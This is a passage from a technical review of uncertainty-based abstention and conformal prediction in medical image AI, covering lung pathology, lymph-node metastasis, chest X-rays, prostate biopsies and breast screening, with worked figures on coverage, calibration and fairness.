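Choosing a cut-off on the test cases is a form of data leakage, meaning that information from the test gets into the system being tested. It can make even a worthless uncertainty score look good. Suppose a system makes 4 errors on 100 test cases and its uncertainty values are random. A researcher sorts the cases from least to most uncertain and puts the cut-off just below the first error. On average, about 19 cases lie below it, all of them right, so the researcher can report 100% accuracy on the answered cases. For new patients below the same cut-off, the system would be right 96% of the time, the same rate as for all other patients.

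Leakage also hides the effects of a new scanner or laboratory. If every slide from a new hospital has twice the usual uncertainty, a researcher who sees those values can double the cut-off, and the system will answer the same share of slides as before. If a hospital installs the system with its original cut-off, the system may set aside most of that hospital's slides.

To avoid this, Dolezal and colleagues divided each training set into five parts. They trained a network on four parts, found the best cut-offs on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been held out once. They kept the lowest tile cut-off and the highest slide cut-off of the five, so the system excludes more tiles and fewer slides. The procedure uses up training slides, and they applied it only to sets of at least 100 slides.

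Studies still differ in how clearly they separate choosing a cut-off from measuring accuracy with it. *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* describes a confidence cut-off of 0.8, chosen through "repeated experiments", which accepted 80.8% of 2,303 images. If those experiments used the same images as the final results, the accuracy on the accepted images is too high by an unknown amount.

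### Results at other hospitals

The first outside test used 416 patients from CPTAC, a multi-institution collection, and the second used 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic. The table compares a plain model, which makes a prediction for every patient, with the model that abstains.

| | CPTAC | Mayo Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plain model on all patients | 85.3% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy of the abstaining model on the patients it answered | 97.5% | 100% |
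| Answered share, across models trained on different numbers of slides | 66–100% | 70.9–94.6% |

Dolezal and colleagues reported that about a quarter of predictions were uncertain overall. If the same share applied in CPTAC, 75 of every 100 patients would get an answer, and about 2 of those answers would be wrong. The plain model made about 15 errors per 100 patients. Setting patients aside may not account for all of the improvement, because the plain model also averaged every tile on the slide, including the uncertain ones.

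The perfect score at the Mayo Clinic is based on between 132 and 176 patients, so the true error rate could still be about 2%. It could be higher for squamous cancers, of which there were only 40. The plain model misread 7 of those, compared with 4 of the 146 adenocarcinomas.

The model's diagnostic AUROC on the withheld Mayo Clinic cases was 0.94, so many of the answers it withheld would have been right. On the withheld CPTAC patients, the best AUROC was 0.75.

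### Tumours that fit neither answer

The researchers then tested the lung model on slides from other organs, where the abstaining version withheld many answers that would have been right. The plain model was already correct on 98.6% of 700 squamous cancers from sites such as the cervix and the oesophagus. The abstaining model answered for 462 of them and was right on 99.8%, so it avoided about 9 errors by withholding 238 answers. Abstention avoided more errors per withheld answer on 2,456 adenocarcinomas from other organs. The plain model got about 580 of them wrong, while the abstaining model answered for 1,458 and got about 70 wrong.

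Another 4,015 slides showed tumours that were neither squamous cancers nor adenocarcinomas, so both of the model's possible answers were wrong. The model withheld its answer on 78.5% of these slides. It gave a confident answer on the other 862, labelling 412 as squamous cancer and 450 as adenocarcinoma.

Dropout did far better on a different test. Dolezal and colleagues used an image generator to make slides that looked halfway between the two lung cancers, and the system classed at most 0.8% of its predictions on them as high-confidence. The spread of the 30 scores evidently identifies images between the two categories well. But an unfamiliar tumour may fall well to one side of the boundary, where all 30 passes agree. A lung biopsy can contain a lymphoma or a tumour that has spread from elsewhere, so a pathologist would have to rule these out before relying on the system.

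Abstention also didn't help when one type of lung cancer was ten times as common as the other in the data. The diagnostic AUROC on confident answers was about the same as the plain model's on all cases. At a ratio of three to one, it was higher than the plain model's once there were at least 200 slides. The largest ten-to-one experiment had only 26 training slides of the rarer cancer, so the cause may be the imbalance or the small number of those slides.

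### Accuracy and the answered share

Two studies show that a model's accuracy on the cases it answers means little without the share of cases it answered. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested a classifier built on LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* looked at images from inside the digestive tract, where the training and test images differed in resolution.

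| | Brain MRI | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| Answered share | 98.2% | 25% |
| Wrong answers given, per 1,000 cases | 22 | 37 |
| Cases handed to doctors, per 1,000 | 18 | 750 |

Abstaining raised the endoscopy system's accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the brain MRI system, but it left doctors with three-quarters of the work. The brain MRI system withheld only 18 answers. Most of these, 12, would have been wrong, but the system still gave the other 22 of its 34 wrong answers.

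On the cases it answered, the system in the endoscopy study caught 61.1% of the abnormal images and cleared 98.5% of the normal ones, with an overall accuracy of 85.2%. These figures imply that almost one in five of its confident "normal" answers was wrong, which casts doubt on the study's conclusion that abstention reliably identifies patients who are confidently normal. When training and test images came from a random split of the same data, the most confident quarter of answers were all correct, so the problem appeared only with the change in resolution.

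A fair comparison of two systems uses the same answered share for both, or the averaged error rate that Jaeger and colleagues favour. *DEGRE* uses the averaged rate on twelve sets of scans and X-rays. It trains a small network to decide when an ensemble should abstain, based on the ensemble's average confidence and the disagreement among its members. The averaged error rate was 68.2% lower than for a standard ensemble. This is a large gain compared with earlier results, in which special measures of spread seldom beat a plain score by much. Such a network must be trained on cases outside the test set, just as a cut-off must be chosen on them.

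Whatever the system withholds, someone else has to diagnose. The accuracy that patients get is

total accuracy = (answered share × accuracy on answered cases) + (withheld share × doctors' accuracy on withheld cases)

With the lung figures (75% of cases kept, 97.5% accuracy on those), total accuracy is 96.9% if doctors are right on 95% of the withheld cases and 93.1% if they are right on 80%. A doctor's average accuracy is the wrong number to put in the formula, because the withheld cases tend to be ambiguous to people too. In one group of uncertain lung tiles near the border between the two cancers, the pathologists judged that most looked ambiguous.

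When a routine lung cancer slide is unclear, guidelines recommend two extra stains, p40 and TTF1, to tell the two types apart. Handing back a slide is less useful when the doctor has only the same blurred image to look at.

### Missed metastases in lymph nodes

Surgeons who remove a tumour usually take nearby lymph nodes too, and a pathologist searches them for cancer that has spread. Most nodes are healthy, so a program that could safely clear them would save a lot of time. The danger is that the program misses a small or unusual metastasis.

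Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification*, built UPATHLN, a system for detecting lymph node metastasis. They developed and tested it on 26,229 lymph nodes from patients with cancers of 14 organs. A classifier uses features from a pathology foundation model to predict whether a node contains cancer. A separate module estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong, and the system sends uncertain nodes to a pathologist. In internal validation, the classifier's diagnostic AUROC was 0.986.

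Zuraw reports in *UPATHLN*, an episode of the *Digital Pathology Podcast*, that the classifier alone missed 60 metastases in an independent set of more than 16,000 nodes, and that the uncertainty module flagged all 60. The module predicts the classifier's loss. It runs alongside the finished classifier, so the developers could train it without changing the classifier's diagnoses.

Wang and colleagues report the result as a conditional sensitivity of 100%, and it also held for seven organs that were not in the training data. The sensitivity is conditional because it counts a flagged metastasis as found, which assumes that the pathologist then recognises it.

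UPATHLN flagged all 60 of the metastases its classifier missed, but a module that flagged every node would also score 100%. With UPATHLN, pathologists did not have to review 73.2% of the healthy nodes. The other 26.8% still needed review because the system had either flagged them as uncertain or wrongly called them cancerous. Flagging about a quarter of nodes at random would have caught about 16 of the 60 missed metastases, so the uncertainty estimate did much better than chance. Even so, 60 out of 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5% among the classifier's errors, and a laboratory that processes enough nodes should expect some metastases to go undetected.

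It is unclear whether the extra module was necessary. A simpler alternative is a cut-off on the classifier's own score, set to flag the same number of nodes. In earlier comparisons by Jaeger and colleagues and the Imperial College team, networks trained to predict another network's confidence did not consistently beat such a cut-off.

### Chest X-rays, one finding at a time

A chest X-ray can be clear about one finding and ambiguous about another, so a system can withhold part of its report. *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019) was an early attempt. For each finding, the network produces two numbers, α and β, which act roughly as amounts of evidence for and against it. The uncertainty is

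u = 2 / (α + β)

With no evidence either way, α and β are both 1 and u is 1. If α and β add up to 20, u is 0.1. The system withholds any finding whose u exceeds a cut-off. Among 689 test images, uncertainty was higher for those with original labels that an expert committee had corrected, so some of the apparent errors removed by withholding findings may be errors in the reference diagnosis.

*AdURA-Net* (2026) includes uncertainty in training. Large chest X-ray collections contain findings that the radiologist's report left uncertain, and this model learns to answer "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". Of its confident answers, 95.28% were right, but like the figures above, this one depends on the share of cases answered.

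In November 2026, Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, described a study in the journal *Scientific Reports* that withholds findings by their entropy. For a finding with score p, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at a score of 0.5, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. It depends only on how far the score is from 0.5, so it ranks the cases for a single finding exactly as the plain confidence score does. The study used a standard convolutional network and three public collections, NIH ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. It used either one cut-off for all findings or a separate one for each, and it also tested models on collections they had not been trained on.

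On the NIH images, withholding the most uncertain 30% of answers raised balanced accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09 for all four findings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased cases caught and the share of healthy cases cleared. The balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. These ranges imply an error of very roughly 0.25 to 0.3 before abstention and about 0.2 after it, so the remaining answers were still often wrong. Yesil reports that the gains persisted when models were applied to a different image collection.

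If a model answers for 70% of films on each of the four findings, radiologists may still need to read more than 30% of the films, because the withheld answers can fall on different films. The share of films with at least one withheld answer would be 30% if the uncertain findings all fell on the same films, and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, if uncertainty about each finding were independent of the others.

### Which patients the system hands back

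A single cut-off can affect groups of patients very differently, and overall accuracy may not show the difference. Suppose a system reads slides from 900 patients with a common cancer and 100 with a rare one.

| | Common cancer | Rare cancer | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with no abstention | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Right answers with abstention | 684 of 720 (95%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 709 of 770 (92%) |

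Abstention raises overall accuracy by 5 points but lowers it for patients with the rare cancer who still get an answer. The model also abstains on half of the patients with the rare cancer, compared with a fifth of the others. When it abstains, the diagnosis takes longer but a doctor reviews the case. This is usually less harmful than a confident wrong answer, which a doctor may never check.

Something similar happened in the study by Lechuga López and colleagues, whose models tended to assign more uncertainty to right answers than to wrong ones, particularly for conditions with few examples. A single entropy cut-off for all findings could have a similar effect on X-rays. A network trained on few cases of a finding may give nearly everyone a score around 0.05, which has an entropy of only 0.29. The system would then almost never withhold its answer on that finding, even for patients who have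 it. A separate cut-off for each finding avoids this imbalance between findings, but patients who have the finding and score 0.05 may still be among the last whose answers the system withholds.

UPATHLN flagged lymph nodes much more often for some cancers than for others. Zuraw gives a rate of 30.2% for nodes from patients with penile cancer, which was absent from training, and about 5% to 10% for the other unfamiliar cancers. The extra caution seems appropriate for penile cancer, since its metastases look unusual. The rate was even higher for lung cancer, at 32.6%, but the cause was often harmless. The module repeatedly flagged black carbon pigment, which collects in the lymph nodes of people who smoke or breathe polluted air, so their slides would go back for manual review more often.

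There is much less evidence on sex and race. VUMC News, the news service of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, reports that the developers of TRUECAM, a system for lung cancer slides, found it improved fairness on both. To check for uneven abstention, a hospital would need to know, for each group, the share of cases the system answered and its accuracy on those cases. The accuracy figure is very imprecise for small groups. If a system answers for 50 patients and is right about 45, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%.

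## Conformal prediction: setting the error rate in advance, from 2022

Conformal prediction starts from a chosen error rate, unlike a cut-off chosen with Youden's index. If a hospital decides to tolerate errors in 10% of cases, for example, the method turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one at least 90% of the time. The fraction of cases whose set contains the true diagnosis is called the coverage. The set may contain one diagnosis for a clear image and two or three for an ambiguous one. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the method in a 2005 book, and a large test on pathology slides followed in 2022.

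### From 99 calibration cases to a set of diagnoses

The hospital needs calibration cases, which are cases with known diagnoses that the classifier did not train on. The basic version has three steps:

1. For each calibration case, the software subtracts the classifier's score for the true diagnosis from 1. The result, the nonconformity score, is high when the true diagnosis fits poorly. If a melanoma gets a melanoma score of 0.30, its nonconformity score is 0.70.
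2. The software sorts the n nonconformity scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. With 99 cases and an α of 0.10, this is 100 × 0.90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new image, the software computes a nonconformity score for every possible diagnosis and outputs each diagnosis at or below the cut-off.

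If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis that the classifier scores at 0.15 or more. A skin image with scores of 0.60 for a mole, 0.25 for melanoma, 0.10 for benign keratosis and 0.05 for everything else gets the set "mole or melanoma". An image with a score of 0.93 for a mole gets only "mole".

A set can also be empty. If the classifier is very accurate, the cut-off may be as low as 0.30, and a diagnosis then needs a score of at least 0.70 to enter the set. An image with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 gets no diagnosis, so a doctor has to read it.

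The guarantee is

P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Patients who come to one hospital in no particular order, and whose images come from the same scanner, roughly meet this condition.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient's nonconformity score, computed for the true diagnosis, among the 99 calibration scores. Every order is equally likely, so the new score has the same chance of being in each of the 100 positions. The prediction set includes the true diagnosis if its score is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, so the guarantee holds even for a poor one, though its prediction sets will be large.

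### Averages over patients and over calibrations

The guarantee applies to average coverage across all patients. If coverage is 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025), overall coverage met the target on a collection of skin images with seven conditions, but only because coverage for ordinary moles exceeded it. Coverage for every other condition, including melanoma, fell short. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which overall coverage was 84%, above the 80% target, while coverage for one minority class was 44%. Augmenting the training data raised coverage for that class to 76%.

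Class-wise conformal prediction, also called Mondrian, computes a separate cut-off for each diagnosis from the calibration cases that have it, so the guarantee holds for each diagnosis. The same approach works for groups defined by sex, skin colour or scanner. It needs more calibration cases, however. To have 99 for each of seven diagnoses, a hospital needs at least 693, and many more if one diagnosis is rare. If a diagnosis has fewer than nine cases and the error rate is set at 10%, the formula gives a position beyond the last score, so the diagnosis has to go into every set. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with enough labelled cases for the class-wise method might do better to train the classifier on them.

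The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same cut-off for many patients. They calibrated a colon tissue classifier many times with a target coverage of 90%. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations had a true coverage below 85%, while with 200 images none did.

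The theoretical figure is nearly the same. With ten images and a 10% error rate, the cut-off is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten come from the easiest 85% of images, and the probability of that is 0.85^10, or about 20%. With 99 cases, the chance of coverage below 85% is about 6%.

### Prostate biopsies in Stockholm

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied the class-wise method to an AI system for detecting prostate cancer. They used 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men in a Swedish screening trial, with 6,951 biopsies for training the networks and 837 for calibration. They tested the system on another 3,059 biopsies from 676 men. One test set came from the same laboratory and scanners as the training slides, and another contained unusual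 tissue, such as harmless growths that resemble cancer. They set the tolerated error rate to 0.1%.

| | Familiar laboratory, 794 biopsies | Unusual tissue, 179 biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the plain system | 14 | 44 |
| Wrong answers with conformal prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Biopsies labelled "benign or cancer" and flagged for a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |

On the familiar slides, conformal prediction reduced the system's errors from 14 (ten missed cancers and four false alarms) to one missed cancer, but pathologists would have to read the 175 biopsies it flagged. On the unusual tissue, the system flagged nearly everything, which is safe but leaves most of the work to pathologists.

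The calibration set was too small to guarantee a 0.1% error rate, which requires at least 999 calibration cases for each diagnosis. Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. Their formula appears to leave out the "+ 1" in the standard formula, which would explain how the system could give single answers at this setting. With the standard formula, the lowest error rates they could guarantee are about 0.2% for benign biopsies and 0.3% for cancers. The observed error rate is consistent with these limits, at one error in 354 cancers, or 0.3%. The calibration biopsies also came from only 123 men, and biopsies from the same man tend to be alike, so they provide less information than biopsies from 837 separate patients would.

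Mehrtens and colleagues cite this study among those they think misuse conformal prediction by relying on the sets with a single diagnosis. The method limits errors as a share of all cases, and a set with both diagnoses always counts as correct. With two possible diagnoses, a system could meet a 90% coverage guarantee by giving 80% of patients a correct single answer, 10% a wrong one and 10% both diagnoses. It could also meet the guarantee by giving 90% of patients both diagnoses and 10% a wrong single answer, so that every single answer is wrong.

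In Stockholm, 618 of 619 single answers were right. The objection doesn't change this measured result, but the accuracy comes from the networks' scores, not the guarantee. A simple cut-off on those scores, set to withhold the same number of biopsies (175), might have worked as well, but the study did not test one. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend another procedure, which chooses the cut-off so that the error rate among answered cases stays below a limit with a stated probability. This procedure also needs many calibration cases. On lymph-node images, 10,000 calibration cases supported a higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did.

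### Detecting a changed scanner from a few dozen slides

When cases are exchangeable, the observed error rate should match the tolerated rate at every setting, so a mismatch is a sign that something has changed. Olsson and colleagues used this to detect new equipment. They trained the system on images from one scanner and tested it on 449 slides from another. The error rate was above the tolerated rate at every setting. They then compared the system's predictions on the calibration slides and the new slides using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions.

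The test needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner. It needed 10 to detect slides from a hospital in Stockholm with its own laboratory and scanner, and 12 for a hospital in Stavanger, Norway, where different pathologists also made the reference diagnoses. A laboratory could collect that many in a day or two.

The share of cancers also differed, which could have led the test to report a mismatch. Benign biopsies made up 56% of the calibration set, 33% of the Stockholm slides and 71% of those from Stavanger. This is unlikely to explain the scanner result, because the researchers found no significant mismatch when they trained and tested on images from the same scanner, with the same 449 biopsies. They had no such control for the two hospitals, so differences between patients may explain part of the mismatch there. A laboratory that repeated the test every week at the usual 5% significance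 level would also get two or three false alarms a year.

### TRUECAM and lung cancer slides

TRUECAM is a set of additions to an existing pathology classifier. VUMC News reports that the journal *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it on June 23, 2026. The preprint, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, describes three parts:

- A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process changes the network so that images which look different stay apart in its features. Its last layer then gives higher uncertainty to images far from the training examples. Unlike dropout, this takes only one pass per tile.
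- A filter removes ambiguous tiles. It sorts the training tiles into three clusters, one mostly from adenocarcinoma slides, one mostly from squamous cancer slides, and one mixed. It discards the mixed cluster, which held two thirds of the tiles.
- Conformal prediction turns the scores into "adenocarcinoma", "squamous" or both. A set with both counts as abstention.

The researchers used the same two lung cancer collections as Dolezal and colleagues, The Cancer Genome Atlas and CPTAC. In the first collection, they calibrated on 100 patients and tested on 89, and repeated this with 20 trained models and 500 random splits for each. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, a convolutional network with TRUECAM abstained on about 15 of the 89. Wrong answers fell from 14 to fewer than 4, in line with the target.

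With a stricter target of 1%, 1.9% of the definite answers were wrong in the version without the tile filter, nearly twice the target. The guarantee still held because it applies to the error rate among all patients, and the system abstained on most of them. Figures in the preprint imply that only about 32 of the 89 patients got a correct single answer. With 100 calibration patients and a 1% target, the cut-off is the largest of the 100 scores, so one difficult patient can determine how often the system abstains.

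The opposite problem appeared with TITAN, a pathology foundation model. It was already wrong on fewer than 5% of patients, so the method gave some patients empty prediction sets to bring coverage down to the 95% target.

The coverage guarantee fails for tumours from outside the lung, because neither of the possible diagnoses is correct. Zhang and colleagues mixed the lung patients with an equal number of patients who had other cancers, mostly of the bladder. Coverage fell to 47.8%, close to the 47.5% expected from covering 95% of the lung patients and none of the others.

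TRUECAM therefore screens slides before it classifies them. Its screening score ranked a slide from another organ above a lung slide about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the network without TRUECAM. However, to catch 99% of the patients with other cancers, it had to reject 39% of the lung patients. For the convolutional network, low average confidence was the best screening score, but the new measure of distance from the training images did better with two foundation models, UNI and CONCH.

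A further step, conformal risk control, makes the system abstain more often to compensate for unfamiliar slides that pass the screening. This kept coverage near 95% over a wide range of mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar slides. But the cut-off comes from calibration data chosen to represent the mixture, and a laboratory cannot know in advance which unfamiliar tumours it will receive.

The method needs local cases when it is used at a second institution. The researchers did not retrain the convolutional network for CPTAC, but they computed a new cut-off from 100 CPTAC patients and tested it on the other 316. The coverage they found shows that recalibration worked, but not whether the old cut-off would have worked on CPTAC.

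TRUECAM also narrowed differences between groups of patients. Without conformal sets, its largest gap in accuracy between racial groups was smaller than the plain network's, by 38% in the first collection and 78% in CPTAC. With sets at a 10% error rate, the gap in average set size between men and women shrank by 52% and 73%, respectively. These comparisons rest on few patients. In the first collection, the racial groups were "White", "others" and "not reported", and "others" would have had about 20 patients in each evaluation. The analysis compared accuracy and set size but not coverage, so it could have missed a group whose small sets left out the right diagnosis more often.

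The preprint covered only two diagnoses, which it listed as a limitation. The journal version adds slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. A press release from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) reports tests on breast, brain and kidney cancers and on a task with 46 categories.

### Coverage when experts disagree

Coverage is defined by whether the prediction set contains the true diagnosis, but many slides have only a range of expert opinions. Suppose six of ten pathologists call a tumour grade 2 and four call it grade 3. A set containing only grade 2 includes the majority label but covers only 60% of the votes. The meaning of the coverage guarantee therefore depends on how the calibration set was labelled. If the labels are majority votes, 90% coverage means the set contains the majority's answer for 90% of cases. If each label comes from one randomly chosen expert,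 it means the set contains such an expert's answer 90% of the time, which usually requires larger sets.

In *Validation of Conformal Prediction in Cervical Atypia Classification* (2025), Hagos, Suutala and colleagues compared conformal sets with the opinions of several experts. They used cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya and sorted small image tiles into normal, low-grade change, high-grade change and artefact. Four experts labelled all 438 test tiles, with only fair agreement (kappa 0.32).

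The researchers tried three networks and several ways of building the sets. The basic method uses the score described above. An adaptive method adds up the classifier's scores, starting with the most likely diagnosis, until the total reaches the cut-off. This method produces larger sets. The table gives the range across the three networks.

| Target coverage | Basic: coverage of the majority label | Basic: average set size | Adaptive: coverage of the majority label | Adaptive: average set size |
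|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89–93% | 1.6–1.9 | 94–96% | 2.1–2.3 |
| 90% | 81–86% | 1.3–1.5 | 91–94% | 1.7–1.9 |
| 80% | 68–71% | 0.9–1.0 | 86–89% | 1.4–1.6 |

The basic version missed its target every time. The calibration and test tiles were probably not exchangeable, since high-grade tiles made up 3.6% of the calibration set and 8.9% of the test set. The adaptive version mostly met the target because it tends to include more diagnoses than necessary.

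The sets covered the majority label well, but only about a third of them contained exactly the labels that the four experts had used. With one network, the adaptive version gave the right number of labels for 93% of tiles, but the labels were often wrong. Hagos and colleagues warn that a doctor who sees the right diagnosis in a set may also take the others seriously, even though many are unlikely.

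An exact match is a strict test, because a single dissenting expert changes the answer. Olsson and colleagues used a more lenient test on 87 prostate biopsies that 23 specialists had graded from 1 to 5. With a target of 67%, the sets contained 65% of the specialists' votes, and with a target of 80% they contained 83%. Sets with more than one grade typically had two. These results are better than those for the cervical tiles, but extra labels don't lower the score, and a set with all five grades would contain every vote. It is also easier to guess neighbouring grades than to choose between a mild abnormality and an artefact.

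The cervical networks' prediction sets did not reliably grow when the images were unfamiliar. When Hagos and colleagues tested the three networks on pictures of bone marrow, the sets grew for only one of them. Adding noise to the images enlarged the sets for a different one.

### What happens to coverage at another hospital

Conformal prediction has worked as intended in some recent tests. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison on retinal screening, it brought coverage close to the target even for models with badly calibrated scores. Sets built from the raw scores had covered the true diagnosis between 0% and 37% of the time. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that coverage reached the target in every test, on images that included retinal photographs, tissue and X-rays. More accurate models tended to give smaller, more informative sets. *Conformal Risk Control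 for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* extends the approach beyond choosing between diagnoses, to software that searches lung scans for nodules.

The critics don't dispute such results, but object that new patients may not resemble the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on lymph-node images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images from the same clinics. When they tested the networks on images from two other clinics, coverage fell below the target.

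Coverage also fell when they kept the original clinics and changed only the share of images with tumour. In the earlier example, with 95% coverage in one group and 70% in the other, average coverage drops from 90% to 82.5% if the second group grows from a fifth of patients to half. Class-wise cut-offs keep the coverage for each diagnosis the same when the mix of diagnoses changes. They don't help when a new scanner changes how the images look, and the class-wise system of Olsson and colleagues exceeded its tolerated error rate on images from a new scanner.

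Overall coverage can stay high at a new site while coverage for one disease falls well below the target. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, studied models that take both images and text, calibrating them on one collection of skin images and testing them on another. With a target of 95%, one existing method had 96.4% coverage overall but 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin change. The disease that lost coverage differed between models and was not always the rarest, so a hospital could not have predicted it from the number of training cases.

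Their remedy identifies poorly covered diagnoses in one group of cases, computes separate cut-offs for them in another, and always keeps the looser of the old and new cut-offs. Coverage for actinic keratosis rose to 97.0%, and the worst-covered disease reached 95% in all eight combinations of model and test collection. Because the remedy can only add diagnoses to a prediction set, some sets become less informative. Its guarantee also doesn't extend to the new collection, so the coverage reported there is only a measurement.

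Coverage can also vary with how difficult an image is to classify. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test on everyday photographs, a tenth of them from a distorted collection. Standard conformal prediction met its 90% target overall but fell short on images where the classifier was unreliable, which most need larger prediction sets.

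For brain scans pooled from many hospitals, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) concludes that differences in scanners and patients systematically violate exchangeability. It recommends weighting each calibration case by

w(x) = (frequency of images like x at the new site) / (frequency of images like x at the old site)

If a kind of image is twice as common at the new hospital, each old image of that kind is weighted to count twice when the software chooses the cut-off. The hospital needs no new diagnoses for this, but it has to estimate how common each kind of image is, which is difficult for large images. If a new scanner's images look unlike all the old ones, no weighting of the old cases can represent them.

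The more dependable remedy is to recalibrate on local cases. When Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the two new clinics, coverage returned to the target. With 1,000 independent cases and a 90% target, true coverage after a single calibration will normally be between 88% and 92%. The range is wider if some images come from the same patient, because those images aren't independent.

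## AI scores in breast screening, and what regulators ask for, 2022 to 2026

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although they find cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 women. An AI system reliable on easy mammograms could spare them much of this work. Researchers have tested such systems on stored mammograms, in routine German screening and in a Swedish randomised trial. They usually report sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, and specificity, the share of women without cancer who are cleared.

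### Two cut-offs on one score

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an approach called decision referral. A convolutional network gives each examination a cancer score between 0 and 1. Two cut-offs divide the scores into three ranges:

- Below the lower cut-off, the AI classes the examination as normal.
- Above the upper cut-off, the AI classes it as suspicious. This "safety net" is meant to catch cancers that the radiologist would miss.
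- Between the cut-offs, the radiologist decides without seeing the AI's answer.

Confidence here depends only on where the AI's raw score falls, as in the simplest forms of abstention. The researchers used validation cases to set the cut-offs. In their main version, 97% of cancers scored above the lower cut-off and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one, so by design the AI would clear about 3 in 100 cancers and raise a false alarm on about 2 in 100 normal examinations.

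The data came from 1.19 million examinations at eight German screening sites. The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that supplied no training images. The first column gives the percentages used to set the lower and upper cut-offs.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
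| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the main version of decision referral was better on both. This is possible because the AI decided only the cases it classified with high confidence. Its diagnostic AUROC was 0.982 on those and 0.951 on all cases.

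The sensitivities are higher than they would be in practice. The data leave out cancers that both radiologists missed at screening, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every clearance and warning. Vara, which is developing the system, paid for the study.

A Dutch team tested a separate measure of uncertainty by letting the AI decide alone when it was confident and having two radiologists read the rest. On more than 40,000 stored examinations, this cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The team tried eight measures, and *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that those simpler to compute worked at least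 as well as the more demanding ones. This agrees with the earlier comparisons on other kinds of image.

Some AI predictions classed as certain were still wrong. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* gives the example of a 52-year-old woman whom the AI would not have recalled. One of her two radiologists also saw nothing suspicious, but the other did, and further tests found a cancer still confined to the milk ducts.

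### Learning when to rely on the doctor

Decision referral passes cases to a doctor when the AI is unsure, but the doctor may be no better on them. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, describes CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to learn when the doctor tends to do better than the AI. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. It works with AI products that hospitals are not allowed to alter, which are common because regulators often approve AI systems in a fixed form.

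CoDoC estimates how often each score occurs among four groups: ill patients whom the doctor flagged, ill patients whom the doctor missed, healthy patients whom the doctor flagged and healthy patients whom the doctor cleared. It then works out whether handing over cases with a given score would improve a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that sensitivity has weight λ and specificity has weight 1 − λ. At a score where the AI would flag the patient, the change is

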